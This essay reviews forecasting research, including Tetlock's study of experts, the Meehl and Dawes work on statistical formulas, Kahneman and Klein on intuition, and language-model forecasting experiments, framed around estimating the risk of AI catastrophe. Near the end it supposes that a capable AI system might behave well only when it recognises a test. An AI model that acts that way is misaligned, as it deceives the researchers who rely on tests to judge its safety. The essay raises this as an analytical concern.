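The most direct test of the arithmetic comes from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, which used invented situations with known probabilities. In one, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them is a newspaper that may be careful or careless. Given the records, there is a 26% chance that the newspaper is careful. The chance of closure is 11% if it is careful and 37% if it is careless, which gives

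0.26 × 0.11 + 0.74 × 0.37 ≈ 0.30

The figure is 0.31 without rounding the inputs. Seven models from 2026 estimated the whole and each part in separate conversations, and Potash calculated the sum. In some of the situations, the event could happen only if a particular claim was true, so the second term was zero and the sum was just a product of two probabilities, as in a short version of Ruth's tree.

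The models were given all the evidence, so splitting a question into parts couldn't lead to new research. The calculated answer was closer to the truth than the direct one on only 39% to 49% of items, depending on the model. Two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, gave direct answers that were on average within two percentage points of their calculated ones, so the arithmetic could have improved them only slightly.

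When the two answers were far apart, the better method depended on the model. The calculated answer was closer on 64% of such items for Gemini 3.8 Flash but on only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. For every model, the direct answer tended to have larger errors when the gap was large. Someone whose tree and gut estimate disagree could take that as a reason to recheck them, without assuming that the tree is right.

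### Learning how to combine the parts

Decomposition looks more useful when past outcomes determine how to weigh the parts. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that predicts from a model's training data whether the model will become misaligned, that is, behave in ways its developers didn't intend. The system combines four signals using weights learned from earlier cases, and outperformed all 17 leading language models tested. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four signals and combined them itself, it separated the cases about as well as the system did, but its predictions were much worse calibrated.

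*ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026) had models keep notes on which factors had helped or misled their past forecasts. The notes improved both accuracy and calibration on later questions, and revising the notes weekly improved both further. Ruth has no earlier AI catastrophes to learn such lessons from.

Experiments that train models on outcomes also bear on the indicator claim. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026), training on outcomes raised the share of answers that used an explicit forecasting model from 25% to 96%, and the share that started from a base rate from 9% to 50%. This suggests that forecasters can develop explicit methods by learning from results. But in *Alignment Forecasting*, practice with feedback worked better than learning to imitate explanations. A model trained only on the right answers became much better at separating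 the cases, while one trained on written reasoning that had led to right answers didn't.

### What carries over to people

Improvements after decomposition are hard to interpret in language models for the same reasons as in people. If a forecaster says that building a probability tree improved their estimate, the improvement may have come from careful thought or from facts they looked up along the way, rather than from the tree itself.

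The effects may not be the same size in people. Models don't get tired after many sub-questions, and they can use a computer for the multiplication. People may also need help remembering considerations that a model would bring up anyway. Potash's experiment found no benefit from decomposition in models, so it doesn't rule out a benefit for people.

We also learn little about tacit judgment from these experiments. A reasoning model may split a question into parts before it gives a "direct" answer, so the newer tests mostly compare a required structure with the model's default reasoning. Nor can we reliably find out what an answer depended on by asking the model. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* that the factors models name in advance have little relation to the ones on which their forecasts later differ. None of these tests includes a clear equivalent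 of Tomas's forty years of building AI systems.

Ruth might have gained as much by spending the same time thinking and reading about the whole question, then writing down a single number. A test of this on people would have to give two groups equal time and the same sources, and ask only one group for a tree.

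## Hedgehogs, foxes and statistical formulas in Tetlock's study of experts

Tomas's long experience has a closer counterpart in the study that made Tetlock's name, which began decades before the Good Judgment Project. In the mid-1980s, Tetlock started asking people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living to forecast events. He continued for about twenty years and published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. People can cite the book for or against explicit models. Its least accurate experts, the "hedgehogs", relied on one big idea, which sounds like trusting one elaborate model. But the most accurate forecasts in the book came from statistical formulas.

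The 284 participants averaged more than twelve years of experience and answered questions both inside and outside their own fields. In the basic format, which Collins describes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings were supposed to add up to 10.

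This format explains why accounts of the study disagree about its size. Dan Gardner and Tetlock mention "some 28,000 predictions" in their essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), while Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, count 82,361 forecasts. The larger number almost certainly counts each probability separately, and *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) does call the 82,361 "probability estimates". At three to a question, they come from about 27,450 questions. (The division leaves a remainder, so at least one question didn't have exactly three.)

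### How Tetlock sorted the experts

The animal names come from a line of ancient Greek poetry that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin made famous: the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Tetlock's *hedgehogs* apply one big idea everywhere, and his *foxes* combine many partial ideas. Most experts fall in between.

Tetlock placed them on this scale with a thirteen-item questionnaire. The blog post *Quiz* converts his statistical weights into points, giving totals from −54 for a pure hedgehog to +54 for a pure fox. For the heaviest item, worth 7 points, the experts read an explanation of Berlin's distinction and said where they would put themselves. Experts lost 6 points for disliking questions with many possible answers, 5 for believing that simple explanations of politics are within reach, and 4 for making important decisions quickly and confidently. They gained 5 points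 if they could usually see how both sides in a conflict might be right, and another 5 if they stayed eager to hear other opinions after making up their minds.

None of the items measures whether the expert writes down assumptions, assigns probabilities to the parts of a question or builds models, so Ruth could score as either a hedgehog or a fox. She will probably score as a hedgehog if she thinks her tree captures the one thing that matters about AI, and as a fox if she regards it as one of several rough ways to look at the problem.

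### Who was accurate

Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs. The blog post *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* compares both groups to several formulas on an accuracy score from the book, where a higher score means greater accuracy.

| Source of the forecasts | Score |
|---|---|
| Time-series models fitted to past data | 0.070 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case's recent past | 0.035 |
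| Aggressive extrapolation of each case's recent past | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0.000 |
| Base rates for the whole period, including the years to be forecast | 0.000 |
| Equal odds on every outcome | −0.010 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Base rates from the recent past, narrower version | −0.025 |
| Base rates from the recent past, broader version | −0.045 |

Tetlock called assigning equal odds to every outcome the "chimp", after a chimpanzee throwing darts. The average expert barely beat it, and hedgehogs did worse. The extrapolation formulas predicted that each case would continue as it had recently, and only the best foxes came close to their accuracy.

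The fitted models at the top are *autoregressive distributed lag models*. They predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities, such as next year's inflation from recent inflation and interest rates. According to the book, these models explained 47% of the variance in outcomes on average, while the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20% and the worst hedgehogs explained less than 7%. If these figures are squared correlations between forecasts and outcomes, the correlations are about 0.69, 0.45 and 0.26.

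Expertise helped foxes, who forecast better than outsiders in their own field, but hurt hedgehogs, who forecast worse in their own field than outside it. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that hedgehog specialists were especially poor at long-term forecasts and that hedgehogs in general expected too much change. Extrapolation formulas can't make that mistake because they are built on the assumption that things will continue as they are, which probably explains part of their lead.

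Foxes also learned more from their mistakes. Tetlock used Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate how much the experts should have changed their minds after each result. When events contradicted their forecasts, foxes made 59% of the required change and hedgehogs 19%. If a failed forecast should have lowered someone's confidence in a theory by 30 percentage points, a typical fox would have lowered it by about 18 and a typical hedgehog by about 6. Hedgehogs updated much more when events matched their forecasts, making 80% of the required change, compared with 60% for foxes.

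The results aren't encouraging for Tomas either. Education, years of experience and access to classified information made no significant difference to accuracy, and better-known experts did slightly worse. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% confident of something, it happened only about 70% of the time. But the experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, so some knowledge of the subject helps. Collins also reports the economist Bryan Caplan's complaint that the chimp had an unfair advantage, because the questions were hard and all three options were sensible. If one option had been economic growth of a million per cent, the chimp would have given it a one-in-three chance, and the experts would have done much better by comparison.

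### When foxes imagined too much

Tetlock also tested *scenario exercises*, in which people imagine many detailed ways the future could unfold. Consultants sell these exercises as a cure for overconfidence. He tried them on experts with questions about Japan's economy and about whether Canada would break up, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence.

Before the Canadian exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to 1.0, as they should when only one of the possible futures can happen. Tetlock then divided those futures into branches that combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and bad feeling between the two sides. When the experts gave a probability for each branch, the average total rose to 1.58, and the total for foxes rose to 2.09. According to a 2006 post on Econlib, foxes who specialised in the topic were the most affected.

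Support theory predicts something like this, since naming possibilities makes them seem more likely. Hedgehogs were less affected because they dismissed scenarios that didn't fit their theories.

The experts then had to adjust their numbers so that they added up to 1 again, but this didn't correct the error. Suppose a fox gives Canada an 80% chance of staying together and a 20% chance of breaking up. The fox then imagines eight vivid ways for it to break up and gives each a 10% chance, but still gives Canada an 80% chance of staying together. The total is 160%, and scaling everything down to 100% leaves a 50% chance of a break-up. These numbers are invented, but Tetlock's foxes also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, and their accuracy fell to about the hedgehogs' level. Hedgehogs mostly went back to their earlier forecasts, so their accuracy hardly changed. LeCompte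 describes the evidence on accuracy as limited, and two topics are too few to show that every scenario exercise makes forecasts worse.

An explicit model would have made the total of 209% obvious immediately. But the foxes' final numbers added up correctly and were still worse than their initial guesses. A set of numbers can follow the rules of probability and still give far too much weight to unlikely events.

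Ruth's multiplication does protect her from a related mistake. In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Gardner and Tetlock recall that people often think a dam collapse that causes mass drowning in California is more likely than mass drowning there from any cause. That is impossible, because the second includes the first. Someone who multiplies the chance of a collapse by the chance that it drowns many people can't get a result higher than either number. The scenario exercises are more of a warning to people who add up many routes to a catastrophe.

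### Are models a hedgehog's tool?

Some people would call anyone who relies on a single elaborate model a hedgehog. The economist Robin Hanson came close to this in Cato Unbound's *Forecasting Tournaments Should Cast a Wider Net* (2011), where he guessed that all of the roughly six quantitative methods in one competition were "hedgehog approaches". The comparison is partly fair, because a large model fits everything into one framework and its author may become attached to it after months of work.

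Tetlock's hedgehogs did badly because they were too confident, expected too much change and didn't revise their views when events contradicted them. A modeller needn't have any of these faults. Carlsmith published a probability tree for AI risk, but he also gave low and high estimates, asked readers to treat the numbers as tentative and later doubled his central estimate. Someone without a model can also be a hedgehog, and most of Tetlock's hedgehogs probably had none, since he asked them for opinions rather than calculations.

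The table doesn't support the comparison either. The fitted time-series models had the best score even though they applied a single technique to many different subjects. In the scenario exercises, elaborate detail did more harm to foxes than to hedgehogs.

### Did explicit models win?

Some of the formulas beat expert intuition, but two of those in the table did no better than hedgehogs. Both used base rates from the recent past, the kind of simple, explicit starting point that worked well in the Good Judgment Project. A base rate is only as good as the match between the past cases and the question, and a mechanical formula applies it even when the match is poor.

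The successful formulas were also fitted to data or extrapolated from it, so they need past data and belong with the insurer's formula, not Ruth's tree. The blog Bayesian Investor asks how Tetlock could have produced a series of past numbers for a question like the end of apartheid, which is much harder than for inflation. If the fitted models covered only the questions with good data, the gap between 47% and 20% may partly reflect easier questions. Researchers who compare clinical with statistical prediction have found a similar advantage for formulas, again in areas with many past cases.

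Neither conclusion follows from the book, because Tetlock measured how people think and how well formulas predict, but never compared experts who built judgmental models with experts who didn't. The political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2010) makes much the same complaint in *Judging Judgment*. He argues that Tetlock chose people for their knowledge of facts and tested whatever private, "generally opaque" method each of them used, instead of comparing methods.

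Bueno de Mesquita has better evidence about judgmental models, because he built one that runs on expert opinion. Experts on a country estimate how much influence each person or group has over a decision, what each wants and how much each cares. The model then calculates the outcome of the bargaining using game theory, the mathematics of how people act when the result depends on what others do. Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, found that the model and the experts who supplied its numbers both predicted the right direction about 90% of the time. But the model got the exact outcome about 60% of the time, twice as often as the experts, and it was right when the two disagreed.

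This is a success for explicit modelling, because the same people did worse when they skipped the calculation. Gardner and Tetlock reply that beating individual experts isn't very hard. The average forecast of a group often beats 80% or more of its members, so the model should have to beat the average of the experts who supplied its inputs.

Tetlock had already made this objection in 2009, and Bueno de Mesquita had answered it in 2010 with a different test. He used data from 1980 to predict how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year up to 2008, and compared the results with a forecast of no change. His model had larger errors than that forecast in the 1980s and smaller errors after that. But he ran this test after the outcomes were known, and its inputs were mostly economic and political statistics. The test doesn't show whether his method beats an average of expert opinions.

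Even if it does, the experts were estimating things they knew well. Someone who follows Egyptian politics may know exactly what each minister wants but be unable to work out what they will agree on. The experiments on decomposition found that splitting a question works best in that situation. Ruth has no similar advantage when she estimates the chance that a misaligned AI system would escape human control.

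### Doubts about the fox's advantage

*Foxes vs Hedgehogs* explains that Tetlock didn't start with the hypothesis that foxes forecast better than hedgehogs, but arrived at it after looking for links between accuracy and the experts' backgrounds, beliefs and styles of reasoning. Style of reasoning had the strongest link, and chance alone would produce one that strong less than 1% of the time. But checking many traits makes it more likely that at least one will show such a link by luck, so the finding would be more secure if other data supported it.

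John Cochrane, a finance professor, defended hedgehogs by arguing that their strength is conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if a government adopts some policy. Gardner and Tetlock agreed that this should be tested but said the test would be very hard to run, because a forecaster can always claim that the government didn't adopt quite the right policy. They also doubted that the test would vindicate hedgehogs, because experts seem no better at predicting policies than at predicting their effects.

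Foxes stayed ahead of hedgehogs under every scoring adjustment that Tetlock considered reasonable. He tried giving extra credit for correct predictions at 0% or 100%, because another defence of hedgehogs is that they make bold predictions and are sometimes spectacularly right. He also tried adjusting for the difficulty of the questions and giving partial credit for near misses.

Collins raises an objection that matters more for the comparison between Ruth and Tomas. The experts were answering a survey, with no public record and little to lose, and they probably answered many questions off the top of their heads. The study may measure quick opinions more than what a fox or a hedgehog can do with a month to work on one question.

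There has been no clean replication. The Good Judgment Project was the obvious place for one, since it planned to measure the thinking styles of 2,400 volunteers. A personal score sheet from the project includes a hedgehog-fox scale from 1 (fox) to 7 (hedgehog), with an average of 3.81, but it doesn't relate those scores to accuracy. The nearest thing to independent support is the later finding that accurate forecasters weigh competing views more in their explanations, as foxes typically do, but the correlations were fairly weak.

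In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored some of Tetlock's old data. The forecasts were made in 1988 and 1997 and looked up to 25 years ahead, so the last outcomes weren't known until 2022. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. The samples were small and the experts had little time to think. The researchers also had no measure of thinking style, so the study doesn't test the finding about foxes. It does suggest that experience like Tomas's can be useful for some long-range questions. Tetlock and colleagues also complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did in the original study.

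The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts, however, was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. The average fox forecast beat about 70% of individual foxes, while the average hedgehog forecast beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. Hedgehogs make large errors, but they believe in different big ideas, so their errors go in different directions and largely cancel out. Tschoegl and Armstrong suggest that someone who needs a forecast could average the answers of four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog. They also recommend combining expert judgments with formulas, which can improve accuracy even when one of the two is better on its own.

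### Using several models

One person can do something similar by building several models. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compared two ways of making decisions in a 2014 essay, *Sequence Thinking vs. Cluster Thinking*. *Sequence thinking* breaks a question into steps, makes a best guess at each and accepts whatever conclusion follows. *Cluster thinking* looks at the question from several angles and weighs the answers by how far each can be trusted. Any of those angles can be an elaborate model, but an unreliable one gets little weight, however dramatic its conclusion. Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking usually leads to better decisions, and he cites Tetlock's work on foxes in support.

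Suppose Ruth is estimating the chance that a parliament will pass an AI safety law this year. She multiplies the chances that the bill gets through a committee (50%), a vote (50%) and a second chamber (40%), and gets 10%. Then she looks up how often similar bills have passed, which gives 30%. Finally, she models what each party leader wants, which gives 80%. A sequence thinker who trusts the first method would say 10%, while a cluster thinker who trusts all three equally would average them and say 40%.

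The average is safer because a mistake in one model affects it less. If the last step of the tree should have been 80% instead of 40%, correcting it doubles the tree's answer to 20% but raises the average only from 40% to about 43%.

The Brier score rewards this caution. If the law passes, the three separate forecasts get penalties of 0.81, 0.49 and 0.04, which average about 0.45, while the combined forecast gets 0.36. If the law fails, the separate penalties are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.64, which average about 0.25, and the combined forecast gets 0.16. The combined forecast does better by about 0.09 either way, and this is true in general:

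penalty of the average forecast = average penalty of the separate forecasts − variance of the forecasts

The variance here is the average squared distance of the three forecasts from 40%. Ruth could do even better by picking the best of her three models, but only if she knew in advance which one it was. If she picks one at random, she should expect to do worse than if she used the average of the three forecasts.

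The equation also shows that averaging barely helps when the estimates are similar. If Ruth builds three versions of the same tree and each gives about 10%, the variance is close to zero and she gains almost nothing. Models of AI risk can give similar answers because they share mistakes, if the people who built them have read the same arguments and talk to the same people. The answers from Hickman's two trees for AI catastrophe differed almost tenfold, which was enough for averaging to matter.

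Someone still has to choose the weights. If Ruth gives the record of similar bills twice the weight of each of her other two models, her answer falls from 40% to 37.5%. Readers can check the arithmetic in all three models, but her reasons for that weighting may be as hard to explain as Tomas's 10%.

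## When expert intuition can be trusted

People can often judge something well without being able to explain how. You can find a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but you probably couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this *tacit knowledge*, and said in the 1960s that "we can know more than we can tell". Tomas would presumably claim to have this kind of knowledge after forty years of building AI systems.

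The psychologist Gary Klein found that fire commanders used tacit knowledge. Most considered only one plan, although his team had expected them to compare two when they had little time. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how a commander recognised the type of fire, thought of a plan that suited it and imagined carrying it out. If the commander imagined something going wrong, they changed the plan or tried another. Experience also helped commanders notice signs that a house was about to collapse.

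Other researchers studied nurses who could tell that newborn babies were developing dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew, but the researchers asked them about particular cases and identified a set of warning signs. Some of these weren't yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which then became the basis for a training course.

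An expert may have good reasons for a judgment without being able to state them. But experts in some fields can feel just as sure of their judgments and still do worse than a simple formula.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared people's predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. Most of the people were clinical psychologists predicting things like whether a patient would become violent. The formulas used only some of the information the psychologists had, but were more accurate in almost every study.

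*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula. The formula did better in 63 studies, the expert did better in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

Most such formulas get their weights from past outcomes, as an insurer's does. But Dawes found in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even formulas with crude weights beat experts. For instance, someone can predict how well students will do by putting their test scores and grades on a common scale and adding them with equal weight. Dawes also tried random weights, making sure only that each measure counted in the right direction. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 1 is perfect.

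| What people predicted | Judges | Formula imitating each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
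| Professors' later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The figure of 0.19 probably understates the accuracy of the judges, who were an admissions committee. It is based on only 23 students, all of whom the committee had admitted, so the committee's ratings of them had little room to vary. The other rows don't have this problem, and equal weights beat the average judge in all of them.

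Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing which measures to look at but poor at combining them. In one study, doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each sample and rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long patients survived, but a formula combining the features they had recorded did.

### Why formulas win, and what Ruth's tree lacks

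Formulas are consistent, whereas people given the same case twice often reach different conclusions. The second column of numbers in the table shows how much this matters. Researchers worked out the weights each judge seemed to be using, then applied them mechanically to the same kind of case. The resulting formula usually beat the judge, even though it contained only the judge's own policy.

That is encouraging for Ruth, because it shows that a written rule based on someone's opinions can be more accurate than the person. However, the rule does better over many cases because it removes the effects of mood and distraction from each one, and Ruth has only one case. Her multiplication is consistent, but she might choose different inputs next week, just as Carlsmith's central estimate changed with his mood. She could reduce this problem by writing down her six probabilities on several days and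 averaging them, and Tomas could do the same with his single number.

Someone has also checked a formula's fitted weights against outcomes, which Ruth can't do either. Dawes's results suggest that crude weights are often good enough, but they concern formulas that add up measures to rank cases. Suppose two people score applicants on two unrelated measures, and one gives double weight to the first while the other gives double weight to the second. Their scores still have a correlation of 0.80, so they will mostly agree on who is best. But a tree multiplies its probabilities, so halving any one of the six halves the answer. Ranking also doesn't require getting the overall level right, but Ruth is trying to estimate that level. An equal-weights formula can identify the weakest students without showing how many will fail.

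Kahneman and Klein write that a formula can replace human judgment only if it has a suitable list of variables, an outcome that people can measure reliably, a body of similar cases, conditions stable enough that it won't become obsolete, and benefits that justify the cost of building it. A model of AI catastrophe has no body of similar cases, and AI changes quickly.

Dawes describes a useful formula for a problem with no past outcomes to learn from. In 1974 people in Denver were arguing about which bullets the police should use. Researchers asked policymakers what mattered to them, and ballistics experts rated each bullet on how well it stopped someone from shooting back, how badly it would injure them and how much it endangered bystanders. Weighting the three ratings equally, the researchers found a bullet that was better at stopping people and less likely to injure than the standard one,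 and all sides accepted it. The experts could rate the bullets from what they knew about ballistics. Ruth could use her tree in a similar way to compare two safety plans, which is easier than estimating the total risk.

### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Daniel Kahneman was best known for studying the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein for studying its successes. They expected to disagree when they wrote their paper, but they agreed on two conditions that skilled intuition requires.

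1. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues to what will happen.
2. The person must have had enough practice to learn those cues, with quick and clear feedback.

Fires and infections usually meet both conditions. The price of a particular share doesn't meet the first, because any reliable public sign that it was about to rise would already have raised it. An environment can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Poker players lose many good bets, but with practice they get better at recognising which bets are good.

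The ellipse task in Dawes's table met both conditions, because the ellipses' values followed a fixed rule and people learned the right answer after every attempt. The judges' estimates correlated with the true values at 0.84, far higher than in the other rows, though a model with equal weights still did better.

Kahneman and Klein thought long-range political forecasts failed the first condition almost completely. They asked how the twentieth century would have differed if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and whether anyone could know. Still, the success of Tetlock's time-series formulas suggests that some political and economic outcomes are partly predictable.

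People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century doctor had a reputation for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he was predicting. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with such misleading feedback *wicked*.

People can't tell from their own confidence whether their intuition is skilled. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. So if Tomas feels certain about his 10%, an observer can infer very little from that.

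Many professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. Auditors may be good at checking what customers owe a company but bad at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman thought this encourages overconfidence, because success at short-term judgments makes people trust their long-term ones, where feedback is slow and unclear.

### When giving reasons makes judgments worse

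An observer who asks Tomas to explain his judgment may change it. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students rated strawberry jams. Those who analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than those who didn't. In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Their choices moved further from expert opinion when they analysed their reasons or rated every feature of every course.

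Wilson and Schooler suggest that people who look for reasons focus on the wrong features. Rating many features causes a different problem by making the options seem more alike. Ruth's tree could have the first problem if the considerations easiest to write as premises aren't the most important.

Judging jam is very different from judging AI risk, and expert taste is a weak standard for what someone else should like. The result also doesn't mean that people should avoid thinking about hard decisions. *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious* reports several experiments that tested a related claim, that people choose better after a distraction than after conscious thought. The experiments found no such benefit.

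The nurses eventually explained their judgments, with no sign that doing so made those judgments worse. Their interviewers asked about particular babies they had treated, and such questions may be easier to answer accurately than a general question about reasons. Someone who wants to learn from Tomas could similarly ask which systems surprised him and what he noticed beforehand.

### Why a simple rule can beat a detailed model

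In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that people can make better predictions by ignoring some of the information they have. Their argument depends on the difference between *bias* (error from wrong assumptions, such as leaving out something important) and *variance* (error from sensitivity to chance patterns in the data). *Heuristics and the bias-variance trade-off* gives the example of a model that predicts how many pupils will drop out of each school. Adding the school colours might make the model fit past data better by luck, but would make its predictions for new schools worse.

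Suppose someone wants to estimate the average daily sales of two bakeries. In truth, one sells 100 loaves a day on average and the other 110, and sales on any given day typically differ from the average by about 20. A detailed method estimates each bakery from its own records. A simple rule ignores the difference between them and uses one average for both. That average will be close to 105 in the long run, so the rule has a bias of 5 for each bakery. With n days of records per bakery, and assuming the days are independent, the average squared errors are

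detailed method: 0² + 20²/n = 400/n

simple rule: 5² + 20²/(2n) = 25 + 200/n

The simple rule's variance is half the detailed method's because it averages twice as many days. With two days of records, the detailed method's error is 200 and the simple rule's is 125, so ignoring a real difference between the bakeries gives better estimates. With eight days, both errors are 50. With twenty days, the detailed method is more accurate, with an error of 20 compared with 35 for the simple rule.

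The same effect explains why equal weights beat fitted weights in three rows of Dawes's table. Dawes says fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per variable before they do better than equal weights.

This is a reason to be suspicious of a very detailed model of AI risk. Ruth's inputs are opinions rather than estimates from a sample, but each new input still adds error, and she has no data to show whether the extra detail makes up for it. But the argument doesn't favour tacit judgment in general. "Use one average for both bakeries" is an explicit rule that anyone can check, while Tomas's intuition may be much more complicated and just as easily swayed by chance events, such as a project that went badly last month.

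### Testing the intuition of AI researchers

Tomas's experience may be useful for some questions about AI and not for others. AI researchers get the most practice at predicting whether an experiment will work, and they often find out within days or weeks. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether researchers are good at these predictions. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways to get a language model to ignore its safety rules, and asked which had done better on most of the tests in the paper. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds spent about nine minutes judging each pair, and the majority's choice counted as their answer.

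The researchers' majority vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about the same as tossing a coin. With so few pairs, its true accuracy could be between roughly 35% and 63%. Wen and colleagues also picked the best-scoring researcher on each of the five topics, and together these five got 60%. That isn't evidence of skill, because picking the top scorers afterwards rewards luck. If five people tossed coins for nine pairs, the best score would average about 69%. Each researcher sided with the majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected from coin-tossing.

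A language model did better after learning from results. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs, giving it only the ideas, related papers and the winners. It then got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right, and its accuracy on the full set of 1,585 rose from about 51% to 77%. So the environment had patterns to learn, and the human researchers may have lacked enough practice, since one researcher sees far fewer than 6,000 comparisons with clear results.

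The trained model, which Wen and colleagues call a black box, is a good example of successful tacit judgment because it gives answers without reasons. When they trained it to write out its reasoning first, using GPT-4.1 explanations that had led to correct answers, it got only 48% right. They suspect that the explanations were poor. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that small models trained on outcomes matched or beat leading models without that training.

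Wen and colleagues can't rule out that their model relies on superficial features of the ideas, though it passed most of their checks for this. It got 21 of 33 unpublished comparisons right, but random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The researchers were also judging short summaries of other people's ideas. Tomas may be better at predicting the results of his own projects, which he knows in more detail.

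Neuroscience experts did show some awareness of their own accuracy. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) found that both they and the models were right more often when they were more confident. Wen and colleagues consider that task much easier because it involved distinguishing a real study summary from one with altered results.

People get less practice at predicting next year's AI capabilities. Progress on many tests has followed fairly steady trends, so forecasters can learn from past results, but they can check a one-year forecast only once a year. In forty years Tomas has had at most forty such checks, mostly on systems very unlike today's. Extrapolating the trend with a formula may be a better starting point than his intuition.

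It is even harder to judge whether an alignment method, a technique for making AI systems do what their developers intend, will keep working on more capable systems. Researchers get some feedback each time they try an old method on a new model, but this feedback could be misleading. If a more capable system behaved well only when it recognised a test, each test it passed would make researchers more confident in a method that had failed.

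No one has practiced predicting an AI catastrophe that ends human control, so by Kahneman and Klein's conditions, Tomas's experience gives his 10% little support. Ruth's tree has the same problem at the step in which humans lose control, because she has had no feedback on that kind of estimate either. But the tree lets her ask experienced people about the other steps separately. Someone who has watched many companies release products under pressure may be good at judging how often they ignore warnings, even without any skill at predicting catastrophes.

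### When invented numbers do harm

Yudkowsky argues in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* that people with only a gut feeling often shouldn't turn it into a number. A baseball player who tried to calculate where a ball would land would probably drop it, because arithmetic with made-up probabilities would interfere with the brain's already good way of handling the uncertainty. Yudkowsky still accepts probability theory, whose theorems require people to act as if they had consistent probabilities but not to write them down, as *The Bayesian Mindset* also explains.

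Yudkowsky's main example is a conference talk about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Physicists had published arguments that it couldn't destroy the world. The speaker gave at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that those arguments contained a mistake, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world if they did. The product is at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of destroying the world, which the speaker thought was too high to turn the machine on.

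Yudkowsky did not object to the argument without the numbers, but he thought the numbers made shaky reasoning look authoritative. He also thought they made it seem that a better physics paper could settle the matter, when any paper might contain a mistake. He would rather debate a general rule banning any physics experiment that nobody can be absolutely certain is safe, because that would remind people of relevant past cases and of what else the rule would forbid.

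The baseball player, however, has tried to catch thousands of balls and seen where each one landed, which meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Nobody has comparable practice predicting AI catastrophe, so there may be no trained intuition for the invented numbers to disrupt. Someone who refuses to estimate the separate probabilities still has to judge the overall risk, and people are bad at multiplying small probabilities in their heads. It may be better to guess the inputs, do the arithmetic and revise any number that conflicts with the others, though calculating the chance of combined events did not improve accuracy in Wright and colleagues' small experiment.

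Yudkowsky accepts that numbers can expose inconsistencies, as they did in his own reactions to risk. A lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the collider did. Yet he doubts that anyone could make a million statements as secure as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once, which implies that the collider was the greater risk. He didn't know which reaction to change, but he noticed the conflict only by comparing the two risks as numbers.

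## Precise numbers and false precision

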